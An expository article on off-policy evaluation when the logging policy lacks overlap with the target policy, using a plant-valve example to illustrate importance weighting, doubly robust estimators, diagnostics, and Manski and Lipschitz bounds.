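*Off-policy evaluation* predicts the results of a *target policy* from data collected under a different *logging policy*. This can work even if nobody has followed the target policy, provided that the logging policy sometimes chose the actions the target policy would choose. In the simplest setting, each decision is independent of the others. A context $x$ arrives, the logging policy picks an action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, and a loss $Y$ follows. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the example of a website that chooses an advertisement for each visitor. The log records whether the visitor clicked on that advertisement, but not whether they would have clicked on any of the others.

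In the valve example, let the context be the pressure at the start of the shift. Suppose the operators opened the valve to 20% on a random tenth of normal-pressure shifts and a random nine-tenths of high-pressure shifts.

| Pressure | Closed | 20% open | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 675 shifts, mean loss 1 | 75 shifts, mean loss 1 | No record |
| High | 25 shifts, mean loss 29 | 225 shifts, mean loss 5 | No record |

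The overall means are the same as before, 2 for the closed valve and 4 for the valve at 20%. But at high pressure, opening the valve to 20% cuts the loss from 29 to 5.

### Importance weighting

To predict the mean loss if the valve were at 20% on every shift, we can't simply average the 300 recorded openings, because three-quarters of them come from high-pressure shifts and only a quarter of all shifts have high pressure. *Importance weighting*, also called inverse propensity scoring, corrects the proportions. It multiplies each recorded loss by the probability of that action under the target policy $\pi$, divided by its probability under the logging policy:

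$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,Y_i$$

To see why this works, write $\mu(x,a)$ for the mean loss after action $a$ in context $x$. The weighted loss in that context averages

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\mu(x,a)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mu(x,a)$$

The logging probabilities cancel, which leaves the mean loss under the target policy. In the valve log, each opening at normal pressure has a weight of 10, because it stands in for ten shifts, and each opening at high pressure has a weight of $1/0.9\approx1.11$. The estimated mean loss for always opening the valve is $(75\times10\times1+225\times1.11\times5)/1000=2$. The same calculation for always keeping it closed gives 8, so the raw averages, 4 for open and 2 for closed, ranked the two settings in the wrong order.

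A policy that opens the valve fully at high pressure and leaves it closed otherwise would give full opening a weight of $1/0$, which is undefined, so the cancellation fails. A computer program will not report an error, though, because the sum runs over recorded shifts and none of them includes a full opening. The closed shifts at normal pressure contribute $675\times1.11\times1/1000=0.75$ and the high-pressure shifts contribute nothing, so the policy's estimated loss is 0.75, which makes it look better than any policy in the log. If full opening at high pressure actually causes a loss of 60, the policy's true loss is $0.75+0.25\times60=15.75$.

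Sachdeva, Su and Joachims proved in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) that this happens in general. The estimate is off by exactly the expected outcome of the actions missing from the log, because each of them counts as zero. The estimate for an untried action therefore depends only on where zero falls on the scoring scale. When the numbers are losses, zero is the best possible score. If the plant had scored each shift as 100 minus the loss, zero would be the worst, and the same log would make full opening look disastrous.

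The error becomes more dangerous when an agent searches for the policy with the best estimate, since the search will tend to favor policies whose estimates are most inflated by gaps in the data. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example in which rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy earns −0.1 and a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad policy takes unrecorded actions at least 60% of the time, the learner may choose it even with infinite data.

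### Outcome modelling

The second approach, *outcome modelling* or imputation, fits a model $\hat\mu(x,a)$ to the recorded losses and uses it to fill in the loss for whatever the target policy would do:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat\mu(x_i,a)$$

(DM stands for "direct method", another of its names.) For the valve at 20%, a model that reproduces the means in the log gives $0.75\times1+0.25\times5=2$, in agreement with importance weighting. For full opening, the model has to extrapolate, and the answer depends on its shape. Here are four curves for the loss at high pressure:

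| Shape of the model | Closed | 20% open | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 29 | 5 | −91 |
| Exponential decay | 29 | 5 | 0.004 |
| Same loss for any opening | 29 | 5 | 5 |
| Falls at first, then rises when the catch tank overflows | 29 | 5 | 60 |

All four fit the recorded means exactly. An engineer would reject the straight line, since a loss can't be negative, but nothing in the log distinguishes the other three. It doesn't help to compare the models in the usual way, by holding back some of the data and seeing which model predicts it best, because the valve was closed or at 20% on every recorded shift.

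### The doubly robust combination

Each method has its own weakness. Dudík and colleagues observe that outcome models tend to be biased, while importance weights produce estimates that vary a great deal from one dataset to the next. The *doubly robust* estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat\mu(x_i,a)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat\mu(x_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

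The estimate needs either the model or the logging probabilities to be accurate, but not both. Suppose the model puts the loss for a 20% opening at high pressure at 3, when it is really 5. The first term then gives 1.5 for a valve that is always at 20%. The losses for the 225 recorded openings at high pressure exceed the prediction by 2 on average, so the second term adds $225\times1.11\times2/1000=0.5$, which gives the right answer of 2. If instead the model is right and the logging probabilities are wrong, the differences average zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

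The doubly robust estimator can correct the model's errors only for actions in the log. For a policy of always opening the valve fully, every recorded shift has a weight of zero, so the correction is zero and the estimate is just the model's prediction. Tamano (2025) notes in *DOLCE* that where support is missing, the estimator's bias comes from the model's error on the unsupported actions.

Tamano's own method relaxes the overlap requirement by using earlier contexts. If operators never took an action at today's pressure, they may still have taken it on shifts where the pressure matched today's an hour earlier and then diverged. Under some assumptions about the model's errors, data from those shifts can supply the correction. But someone must still have taken the action at some point.

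### Two ways for overlap to fail

All three estimators depend on *overlap*, also called positivity. For every context $x$ that can occur,

$$\pi(a\mid x)>0\quad\text{implies}\quad\pi_0(a\mid x)>0$$

A stricter version of overlap requires the logging probability to exceed some fixed number $\varepsilon$. Estimating a causal effect also requires assuming that the recorded loss is the potential outcome of the action taken, and that no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of action and the loss. Bonvini, McClean and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental causal effects*, point out that overlap is the only one of these three assumptions that data can test, at least in principle. Researchers often don't test it, and 54 of the 79 studies reviewed in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* never mentioned it.

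A *structural* violation means the action could not have occurred. For example, a mechanical stop might keep the operators from opening the valve past 20% at high pressure. In a *practical* violation, they could have opened it further but rarely or never did. More data eventually fixes a practical violation, but according to *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023), a structural one would remain even with an infinite sample.

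The data often fit both explanations. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) describes a sample in which all 15 people in one group took the action under study. The sample could have come from either of two populations. In one, people of this kind cannot go without the action. In the other, each has a 1% chance of going without it, so all 15 would still take it 86% of the time. Telling the two populations apart requires background knowledge.

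Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, argue that truly structural violations are extremely rare. Even when a treatment is illegal or medically inadvisable, somebody may receive it, so its probability is tiny but not zero. This is a fair point about patients, but such a tiny probability is little help in a plant. If a faulty stop let the valve open fully on one shift in a million, a plant running three shifts a day would wait about 900 years, on average, for one record.

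### An action logged once in a thousand shifts

Suppose the operators do open the valve fully, at random, with a probability of 0.001 on each shift. Overlap holds, and importance weighting is unbiased. Each recorded full opening has a weight of 1,000. But the probability that a log of 1,000 shifts contains no full opening at all is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx0.37$$

If full opening always costs 60, the estimated loss for a policy of always opening the valve fully depends on how many full openings happen to be in the log:

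| Full openings in the log | Share of logs | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 60 |
| 2 | 18% | 120 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 180 or more |

These estimates average 60, as they should. But more than a third of the logs would make the action look perfectly safe, and about a quarter would give an estimated loss above 100, the maximum on the scale.

A better estimator can reduce this uncertainty only up to a limit. Bonvini and colleagues give a formula for the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator of an average effect can achieve in large samples, and it includes the variance of the outcome divided by the probability of the action. If losses after full opening had a variance of 900, this term would be $900/0.001=900{,}000$ per shift, or 900 for an average over 1,000 shifts. A single deliberate test would have the same variance, so the 1,000 shifts provide about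 as much information about full opening as one test. Bonvini and colleagues add that simple regression can hide this uncertainty, but only by extrapolating, which replaces the variance with bias. With a series of decisions, the weights multiply and the variance grows exponentially with the number of steps, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*.

The single record may also be misleading. Suppose full opening is usually harmless but overflows the tank one time in ten. Then an overflow occurs on one shift in 10,000, and about 90% of 1,000-shift logs will contain no overflow.

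### The rule of three

A clean record does put some limit on the danger. If each trial has a probability $p$ of catastrophe, the chance of $n$ safe trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ for which a clean record would still have at least a 5% chance is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, after $n$ trials without a catastrophe, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death, and applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from damage to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the data were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

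By this rule, we would need about 30,000 safe trials to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. That is 27 years of opening the valve fully on every shift, at three shifts a day. The trials must also be independent and resemble the case at hand.

Most importantly, the trials must be of the action in question. If none of the 1,000 logged shifts ended in a spill, the spill probability under the operators' way of running the plant is below about 0.3% per shift. The 300 openings to 20% give an upper bound of 1% for that setting. Full opening was never tried, so $n=0$ and $(1-p)^0=1$ for every $p$, which means the record can't rule out any spill probability for it.

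Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to using such bounds as estimates. They argue that a deliberately cautious figure can backfire in later calculations, and that analysts should be candid and include everything else they know. For the valve, ten safe trials of a 30% opening would give a bound of 26%, compared with 1% for the 20% opening, but most of that difference reflects the number of trials rather than the danger. An agent that chose the action with the lowest bound would keep choosing whatever the operators had done most often. An engineer who knows the volume of the catch tank can make a better estimate, but it then depends on that knowledge rather than on the log.

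### Careful operators leave the largest gaps

The log has the fewest records of the actions that operators expect to be most harmful. Suppose the operators' probability of taking an action falls tenfold for every 20 points of loss they expect from it. They take an action with an expected loss of 20 about once in 10 shifts, one with an expected loss of 60 once in 1,000, and one with an expected loss of 100 once in 100,000. The importance weights are 10, 1,000 and 100,000, which are also the average numbers of shifts needed to collect one record. The amount of data needed therefore grows exponentially with the expected harm. Operators who are better at recognizing danger leave less data about it for an agent to learn from. An agent with a working impact penalty would leave the same gap in the log for its successor.

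Many organizations put their caution into fixed rules. Tamano mentions clinical guidelines that exclude certain treatments for certain patients. If a plant's written procedure is to open the valve to 20% above a certain pressure and keep it closed below, even the two familiar settings never overlap, because they are never used at the same pressure. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) partly addresses this by comparing cases close to the threshold, where nearly identical contexts led to different actions. This could help with the choice between closed and 20% around that pressure, but not with predicting the effects of full opening, which the procedure never calls for.

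When careful people take a dangerous action, they usually choose a moment when it is less dangerous. The operators might open the valve fully only when they can see that the catch tank is empty. If the log leaves out the tank level, that level is a *confounder*, an unrecorded factor that influenced both the action and the loss, and full opening will look safer than it is. If the log includes the tank level, the agent can see that every full opening took place with an empty tank, so it has no data on opening the valve fully when the tank is full. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that the same trade-off arises in general, because recording more variables makes hidden confounding less likely but makes overlap harder to satisfy. With only ten yes-or-no readings per shift, there are 1,024 possible contexts, more than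 the number of shifts in the log.

### Checking for gaps

The most common diagnostic is the *effective sample size*, calculated from the weights $w_i$:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes the effective sample size as the number of full-information examples that the data can supply. This number can be much smaller than the number of records. In a study of stroke treatment, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), records from 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6.

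A low figure is a good reason for distrust, but a high one is not a good reason for trust. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) also recommends checking that the estimate has a narrow confidence interval and that the average weight is close to 1. The valve log shows why the average weight matters:

| Target policy | True loss | Estimated loss | Effective sample size | Average weight |
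|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20% open | 2 | 2 | 129 | 1 |
| Always closed | 8 | 8 | 300 | 1 |
| Fully open at high pressure, otherwise closed | 15.75 | 0.75 | 675 | 0.75 |

The policy with the worst estimate has by far the largest effective sample size, because the formula uses only the shifts on which the policy agrees with the operators. The average weight does reveal the problem, because it falls short of 1 by exactly the share of decisions for which the log has no data. But if the policy opened the valve fully on only one shift in 1,000, the shortfall would be 0.001, about a tenth of the ordinary random variation in a log of this size. Emergency actions are rare, so this check is likely to miss them.

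Both diagnostics need the logging probabilities, or *propensities*, which analysts often have to estimate. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) uses five datasets to test how much this estimation matters. Importance weighting failed in 6.3% of cases with exact propensities and in 37% to 63% with estimated ones. The effective sample size ranked logging environments by risk fairly well, scoring 0.85 where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A poor propensity model reduced the score to 0.05, so it nearly always labelled the riskier environment as the safer one. Even with good propensities, the effective sample size was weak at comparing policies within a single log, which the valve agent would need it to do.

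An estimated propensity can also hide an empty cell, meaning a group in which nobody took the action. Zivich and colleagues note that logistic regression never returns a probability of exactly zero, even for such a group. A random forest, a more flexible method, gave similar probabilities when they required at least ten people in each of its final groups. When they required only five, it could return zero, which revealed the gap, and the estimate broke down.

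An analyst can also ignore the weights and measure how far an action lies from the recorded ones. One test, which *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) attributes to King and Zeng, is whether a new point lies inside the smallest convex shape that contains the data. A 10% opening passes because it lies between the recorded settings, whereas full opening fails. With many variables, almost every new point fails. Ring and Schomaker propose a graded measure, which counts how much data lies near each point where the analyst needs a prediction. The analyst has to decide what counts as near and how much data is enough. These choices are unavoidable for continuous quantities such as valve openings, because exact values seldom recur. Most engineers would accept data on a 20% opening as evidence about 22%, but the distance to 100% does not show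 whether the tank overflows somewhere in between.

Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, suggest a simulation instead. The analyst fits a model to the data, generates artificial datasets from it, and checks whether the estimator recovers the correct answer for the simulated world. Ring and Schomaker call the resulting bias estimate optimistic and treat it mainly as a warning sign. The simulation can't reveal effects that the fitted model leaves out, such as a plant overflowing.

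### Repairs and what they give up

According to Petersen and colleagues, the usual responses to poor overlap all move away from the original question to one that the data can answer. That can be sensible when the excluded cases are unimportant, but here they are the untried high-impact actions whose effects we want to predict.

Clipping, the simplest fix, replaces any weight above a maximum $M$ with $M$. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) explains that a large $M$ leaves little bias but a lot of variance, and a small $M$ does the opposite. In the example with one full opening per 1,000 shifts, setting $M$ to 50 reduces the contribution of each recorded full opening from 60 to 3. The estimate then varies much less, but on average it misses 95% of the harm.

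Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, faced this problem when building a test of whether a policy trained in simulation is safe to deploy. The test uses only data from a policy already known to be safe. They show that clipping can only lower the estimated cost, which can make an unsafe policy look safe, and they recommend monitoring the average weight after clipping. It should be 1, and in the valve example it is 0.05. For a single decision, clipping hides at most the largest possible cost multiplied by the shortfall, here $100\times0.95=95$. The low average is a useful warning, but with a bound this large the true cost could be almost anywhere on the scale. Their result also requires that the safe policy sometimes takes every action the new one might take, since an action it never takes doesn't appear in the data and so has no large weight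 to clip.

Trimming removes the cases in which an action was very unlikely, and the analyst estimates the effect on the rest. Suppose the operators open the valve fully on a tenth of maintenance shifts, when the vessel is nearly empty, and never at high pressure. Trimming leaves only the maintenance shifts, and the analyst correctly finds that full opening does no harm on them. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* that restricting the population this way is sometimes called "moving the goalposts", and that it changes the scientific question.

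Designers can also restrict what the agent does. Sachdeva and colleagues consider forbidding every action that the logging policy never took in the given context. This makes importance weighting unbiased again, but the agent can then never choose one of those actions, even when it is the best. A looser version lets the agent take them in no more than a small share of decisions. They found this version particularly effective, but they were writing about systems such as film recommenders, in which each decision matters about equally. A limit of 1% would still allow the valve agent ten full openings in 1,000 shifts, and all ten could come when the catch tank was full.

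The last option is to study a milder intervention. For the valve, this could mean predicting the effect of a 25% opening. A more general version comes from Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*. Instead of asking what would happen if everyone took an action, Kennedy asks what would happen if the odds of taking it were multiplied by some number $\delta$. If the original probability is $\pi_0$, the new one is

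$$q=\frac{\delta\,\pi_0}{\delta\,\pi_0+1-\pi_0}$$

With $\delta=1.5$, a probability of 50% rises to 60%, and 5% rises to 7.3%. Because the new policy stays close to the old one, the estimate needs no overlap assumption. In the valve log, doubling the odds of a 20% opening would raise its probability from 10% to 18% at normal pressure and from 90% to 95% at high pressure. The mean loss over all shifts would fall from 2.6 to 2.3. An operator thinking of opening the valve slightly more often could use that figure.

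Kennedy acknowledges that such results are better for describing how outcomes respond to gradual change than for recommending what to do. If an action has a small but positive probability, a large enough $\delta$ makes it common, but the weights become large again. For example, if full opening has a probability of 0.001, multiplying its odds by 1,000 raises the probability to 50%, and each recorded instance has a weight of 500. If an action has a probability of zero, $q$ is zero whatever the value of $\delta$. In that case, the method correctly predicts that multiplying the odds of full opening by a million would have no effect, because the valve would still never fully open.

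## Bounds on the effect of an action with no data

When the data can't single out one answer, an analyst can still report every answer consistent with the data and some stated assumptions. This method, called *partial identification*, produces a range instead of a single estimate, even when overlap fails completely. The range may be too wide to be useful, and narrowing it takes further assumptions.

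### What the scale alone allows

The weakest useful assumption is that the outcome has a smallest and a largest possible value. Losses at the plant run from 0 to 100, so the mean loss after full opening must also lie in that range. These ranges are called *Manski bounds*, after the economist Charles Manski, who published them in 1990. James Robins had derived them independently in 1989.

The bounds are more informative for a policy that takes the untried action only some of the time. The policy from the earlier example opens the valve fully at high pressure, which occurs on a quarter of shifts, and keeps it closed otherwise. The normal-pressure shifts contribute 0.75 to the mean loss, and the high-pressure shifts contribute between $0.25\times0=0$ and $0.25\times100=25$. The policy's mean loss therefore lies between 0.75 and 25.75, which includes the true value of 15.75. The importance-weighted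 estimate, 0.75, equals the lower bound, which is the best case.

The width of the range is the share of decisions without data multiplied by the length of the scale. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, apply the same idea to actions that are rare but have some data. Where an action's probability is below a chosen threshold, such as 1%, they ignore the few records and use the ends of the scale. A higher threshold widens the range but removes more of the very large weights that make estimates unstable. In simulations where some actions were rare, their intervals were narrower than conventional confidence intervals and contained the true effect more often.

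The range for a policy's mean loss can be narrow even when the range for a single decision is wide. If a policy opens the valve fully only in an emergency that occurs on one shift in 1,000, the range for its mean loss is only 0.1 wide, because that shift makes up a thousandth of the average. When the agent has to decide whether to open the valve on that shift, the range for the loss from opening it is still 0 to 100.

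### A limit on how fast the outcome can change

To get a narrower range, we need an assumption that connects full opening to the settings operators have used. A common choice is a *Lipschitz* assumption, which limits how fast the mean outcome can change. If $\mu(a)$ is the mean loss when the valve is open by $a$ percent, the assumption is that for any two openings $a$ and $b$,

$$|\mu(a)-\mu(b)|\le L\,|a-b|$$

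The constant $L$ is the steepest slope allowed, in points of loss per percentage point of opening.

Suppose for now that the operators chose the setting at random, so that the raw means in the log, 2 for the closed valve and 4 for the valve at 20%, are the true mean losses. Full opening is 80 points away from the 20% setting and 100 points away from the closed one, so

$$4-80L\le\mu(100)\le4+80L\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2-100L\le\mu(100)\le2+100L$$

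Both conditions must hold, and the loss must also stay between 0 and 100, so we keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. In the log, the mean loss rises by 2 over the first 20 points, a slope of 0.1, so $L$ cannot be very small.

| $L$ | Limits from the 20% setting | Limits from the closed setting | Range for full opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −4 to 12 | −8 to 12 | 0 to 12 |
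| 0.5 | −36 to 44 | −48 to 52 | 0 to 44 |
| 1 | −76 to 84 | −98 to 102 | 0 to 84 |
| 1.2 or more | At least −92 to 100 | At least −118 to 122 | 0 to 100 |

The same log therefore supports a range of 0 to 12 or 0 to 84, depending on a number the analyst supplies.

It is generous to assume that the operators chose valve settings at random. When we separated the shifts by pressure, the mean loss at high pressure fell from 29 with the valve closed to 5 with the valve at 20%, a slope of 1.2 per percentage point. So $L$ must be at least 1.2, and the upper limit for full opening is at least $5+80\times1.2=101$. Even the smallest possible $L$ therefore allows every loss on the scale at high pressure, which is when the agent would consider full opening.

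Assumptions about the shape of the curve can also narrow the range. If each extra point of opening adds at least as much loss as the one before, the straight line through the recorded means of 2 and 4 is a lower limit, and the range for full opening is 12 to 100. If each extra point adds no more than the one before, the line is an upper limit, and the range is 0 to 12. Both assumptions fit the log, although their ranges overlap only at 12.

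Economists often have better grounds for choosing a shape. Higbee (2022), in *Policy Learning with New Treatments*, used data from an experiment in rural Kenya that offered households a connection to the electrical grid for 0, 15, 25 or 35 thousand shillings. Higbee assumed that demand falls as the price rises, and falls more slowly at higher prices. These assumptions bounded demand at every step of 2.5 thousand shillings, and the resulting policy gave more than 97% of the population a price that the experiment had never offered. This is a good result for untried actions, but every new price lay between two tested ones, so the data limited demand from both sides. Test data cannot limit the effect of full opening in this way, because full opening lies far beyond the last tested setting.

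### A burst pipe

Now suppose that the outlet pipe bursts if the valve is more than 60% open. Up to 60%, the mean loss rises by 0.1 per percentage point, reaching 8. Above 60%, the loss is 90. The log covers only a closed valve and a valve 20% open, so it would look the same with a stronger pipe.

The true loss from full opening is 90, which is outside the ranges for $L=0.1$, $L=0.5$ and $L=1$. Further safe trials would narrow the ranges and move them further from the true loss, even though every trial would be consistent with the assumption. Suppose the operators work their way up to 55%, where the mean loss is 7.5. Full opening is then only 45 points from the nearest record, so the upper limit falls from 84 to 52.5 for $L=1$ and from 44 to 30 for $L=0.5$.

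No finite $L$ describes a curve with a sudden jump. But the calculation applies the limit only between recorded settings and untried ones, so a large enough $L$ can still give a correct range if the jump is some distance from the data. With records at 0% and 20% only, $L$ must allow the loss to climb from 4 to 90 within 40 points, so it must be at least 2.15. At 2.15, the range for any opening above about 65% is 0 to 100. Allowing for the burst pipe therefore gives the same range for full opening as assuming only that the loss lies between 0 and 100.

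### Splitting a policy into supported and unsupported parts

The valve calculation concerned one action. Khan and colleagues developed a version for whole policies, which may have data for some decisions and not for others. For a single action $a$, write $\pi(X)$ and $\pi_0(X)$ for its probabilities in context $X$ under the target and logging policies. The action's contribution to the policy's value splits into two parts:

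$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(a)\,\pi(X)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi_0(X)>0\}\big]}_{\text{overlap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(a)\,\pi(X)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi_0(X)=0\}\big]}_{\text{no overlap}}$$

Importance weighting or a doubly robust estimator can supply the first part. For the second, Khan and colleagues look for the lowest and highest values that a Lipschitz assumption permits. To find the lowest, they give each case $i$ an unknown mean outcome $t_i$ and minimize

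$$\frac1n\sum_{i:\,\pi_0(X_i)=0}\pi(X_i)\,t_i$$

under two conditions. Where the action has data, $t_j$ must equal the fitted mean $\hat\mu(X_j)$. For every pair of cases, $t_i$ and $t_j$ may differ by at most $L$ times the distance $d(X_i,X_j)$ between their contexts. This is a *linear program*, a standard kind of optimization problem, but it has a condition for every pair of cases. With 10,000 cases there are about 50 million.

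Fortunately, the solution has a simple formula. For each case without data,

$$t_i=\max_{j:\,\pi_0(X_j)>0}\big\{\hat\mu(X_j)-L\,d(X_i,X_j)\big\}$$

The lowest possible value is the highest of the lower limits, as in the valve calculation. Cases without data place no useful limits on one another, because a route from a recorded case through an unrecorded one is at least as long as the direct route, so the limit it gives is never tighter. The highest possible value comes from the same formula with the signs reversed. If the outcome has a known scale, the analyst can cut the limits off at the ends of that scale. Khan and colleagues proved that, as the amount of data grows, the range approaches the narrowest one that the assumption permits.

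This method measures distance between contexts, not between actions. Data on full opening at low pressure can therefore bound the loss from full opening at high pressure, but data on the 20% setting cannot. Suppose the operators had opened the valve fully during maintenance, at a pressure of 1 bar, with a mean loss of 1. If the mean loss can change by at most 5 points per bar, then at 9 bar it lies between 0 and $1+5\times8=41$. The actual log has no full opening at any pressure, so the formula has no observed loss to start from, and the range stays at 0 to 100.

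### Two tests with known answers

Khan and colleagues tested their method on two real datasets in which they created the gaps themselves, so they could check the ranges against the truth.

The first dataset describes yeast samples, each with eight measurements and one of four labels. An action was a guess at the label, with an outcome of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The target policy guessed according to a fitted model's probabilities. The logging policy did the same but never made a guess that the model gave less than a 5% chance. The table shows how often the range contained the target policy's true value, to within 0.01:

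| $L$ | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 97% |
| 5 | 71% | 98% |
| No limit (Manski bounds) | 75% | 99% |

With 10,000 samples and $L=1$, the fitted outcomes always changed faster than the limit allowed, so no range existed and every run counted as a miss. This is encouraging because it shows that data can expose a value of $L$ that is too small, though only where there are data. The larger values worked well partly because they are weak assumptions. With $L=5$, if two samples differ by 0.2 on a single measurement, on a scale from 0 to 1, the outcome of one places no limit on the outcome of the other.

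The second dataset comes from the front page of Yahoo, which showed visitors featured articles at random for ten days in May 2009. Khan and colleagues took one hour of visits and discarded some of them to imitate a more cautious website that showed certain visitors only the more promising articles. They then evaluated policies that would show those visitors a wider choice. Depending on the policy, between 4.3% and 16.8% of the visits lacked overlap. With $L=1$, the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the Manski bounds. For the larger values of $L$, the ranges consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the full random data. A model that only extrapolated overestimated the number of clicks.

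The method gets strong results on the problem it addresses, but that problem is milder than the valve's. The missing visitors resembled visitors in the data, other people had seen each article, and the worst outcome was that nobody clicked.

The squared error of the limits can shrink as slowly as $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of context variables. At that rate, halving it with eight variables takes 32 times as much data. The slow rate also prevents the usual methods from giving a confidence interval, a problem Khan and colleagues left for later work. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, add that the method relies on the fitted means where data exist, so a poor fit there distorts the limits elsewhere. They use ordinary confidence intervals for the cases with overlap, and for the rest they use a worst-case calculation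 that allows for noise in the records.

### Policies that adjust what people already do

Many practical proposals adjust existing behavior instead of replacing it, for example by opening the valve ten percentage points further than the operators did. Statisticians call such a rule a *modified treatment policy*. In August 2026, Koo and colleagues extended Lipschitz bounds to these policies, using a distance that covers both actions and contexts. Their method can therefore use data from the 20% setting to bound the effect of the 30% setting.

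Koo and colleagues mark out a region of actions and contexts with adequate data. If the policy leads to a point inside the region, they estimate the outcome in the usual way. For a point outside, they find the nearest point inside, the *anchor*, and allow the mean outcome to differ from the anchor's by at most $L$ times the distance between the two points. Many outside points can share one anchor on the edge of the region, which makes it hard to calculate a confidence interval. They solve this by moving the anchors slightly inward, by different amounts, so that they no longer coincide. This makes the ranges a little wider but allows the method to account for sampling error.

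In the valve example, the means are still 2 and 4, and $L=0.5$. Adding ten points would move the 700 closed shifts to 10%, where the mean loss is between 0 and 7, and the 300 shifts at 20% to 30%, where it is between 0 and 9. The mean loss over all shifts would then be between 0 and $0.7\times7+0.3\times9=7.6$, compared with 2.6 in the log. With the same $L$, the mean loss at full opening could be as high as 44, so the method is much more informative about small adjustments.

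In simulations, Koo and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true effect at least 95% of the time. Intervals from a standard method that assumed overlap contained it between 59% and 97% of the time. Their coverage was worst where the policy most often took actions outside the data, and it did not steadily improve with more data. When $L$ was set too small, coverage of Koo and colleagues' intervals was still 97% at half the correct value and 93% at a quarter of it. But the simulated outcomes were linear with some interactions between variables, and in the burst-pipe example, none of the three values of $L$ below 1.2 gave a correct range.

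They also studied pesticide exposure and high blood pressure among 259 women in California's Salinas Valley. Exposures to several of the seven pesticide classes rose and fell together. Reducing all seven classes by 20% kept at least 97% of the women within the region of adequate data. Reducing only neonicotinoids, one class of insecticide, by 20% moved nearly half of them outside it, because few women had low exposure to that class and high exposure to the others. Using the standard method, they found that neonicotinoid reductions of 8% or more lowered the risk. With $L=0.15$, the bounds did not show whether reductions of 12% or more would raise or lower it. An analyst who checked each pesticide separately would have found plenty of data at the reduced levels and could easily have missed that the combination of exposures was rare.

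### Hidden confounders

The ranges so far assume no hidden confounders. If the operators watched a gauge whose readings nobody recorded, even the effects of familiar settings are uncertain, and more overlap does not reduce this uncertainty.

Manski's original bounds allow for hidden confounders as well as missing overlap. Suppose we have the valve log without the pressure readings and know nothing about how the operators chose the setting. On the 300 shifts when they opened the valve to 20%, the loss with the valve closed could have been anything from 0 to 100. The mean loss if the valve were always closed is then between $0.7\times2=1.4$ and $1.4+0.3\times100=31.4$. For a valve always at 20%, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 71.2. The effect of choosing 20% instead of closed is between −30.2 and 69.8, so we can't tell which setting is better. As Susmann and colleagues point out, such bounds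 on an effect always include zero. Their own bounds can exclude zero because they assume the data include all the confounders.

*Sensitivity models* take a middle course by limiting how strong a hidden confounder can be. In the *marginal sensitivity model*, which Tan introduced in 2006, $e(a,x)$ is the probability of action $a$ given the recorded context, and $e(a,x,u)$ is its probability given a hidden factor $u$ as well. The model assumes that

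$$\frac1\Gamma\le\frac{e(a,x)}{1-e(a,x)}\cdot\frac{1-e(a,x,u)}{e(a,x,u)}\le\Gamma$$

When $\Gamma=1$, the hidden factor does not affect the choice, and when $\Gamma=2$, it can at most double or halve the odds of the action.

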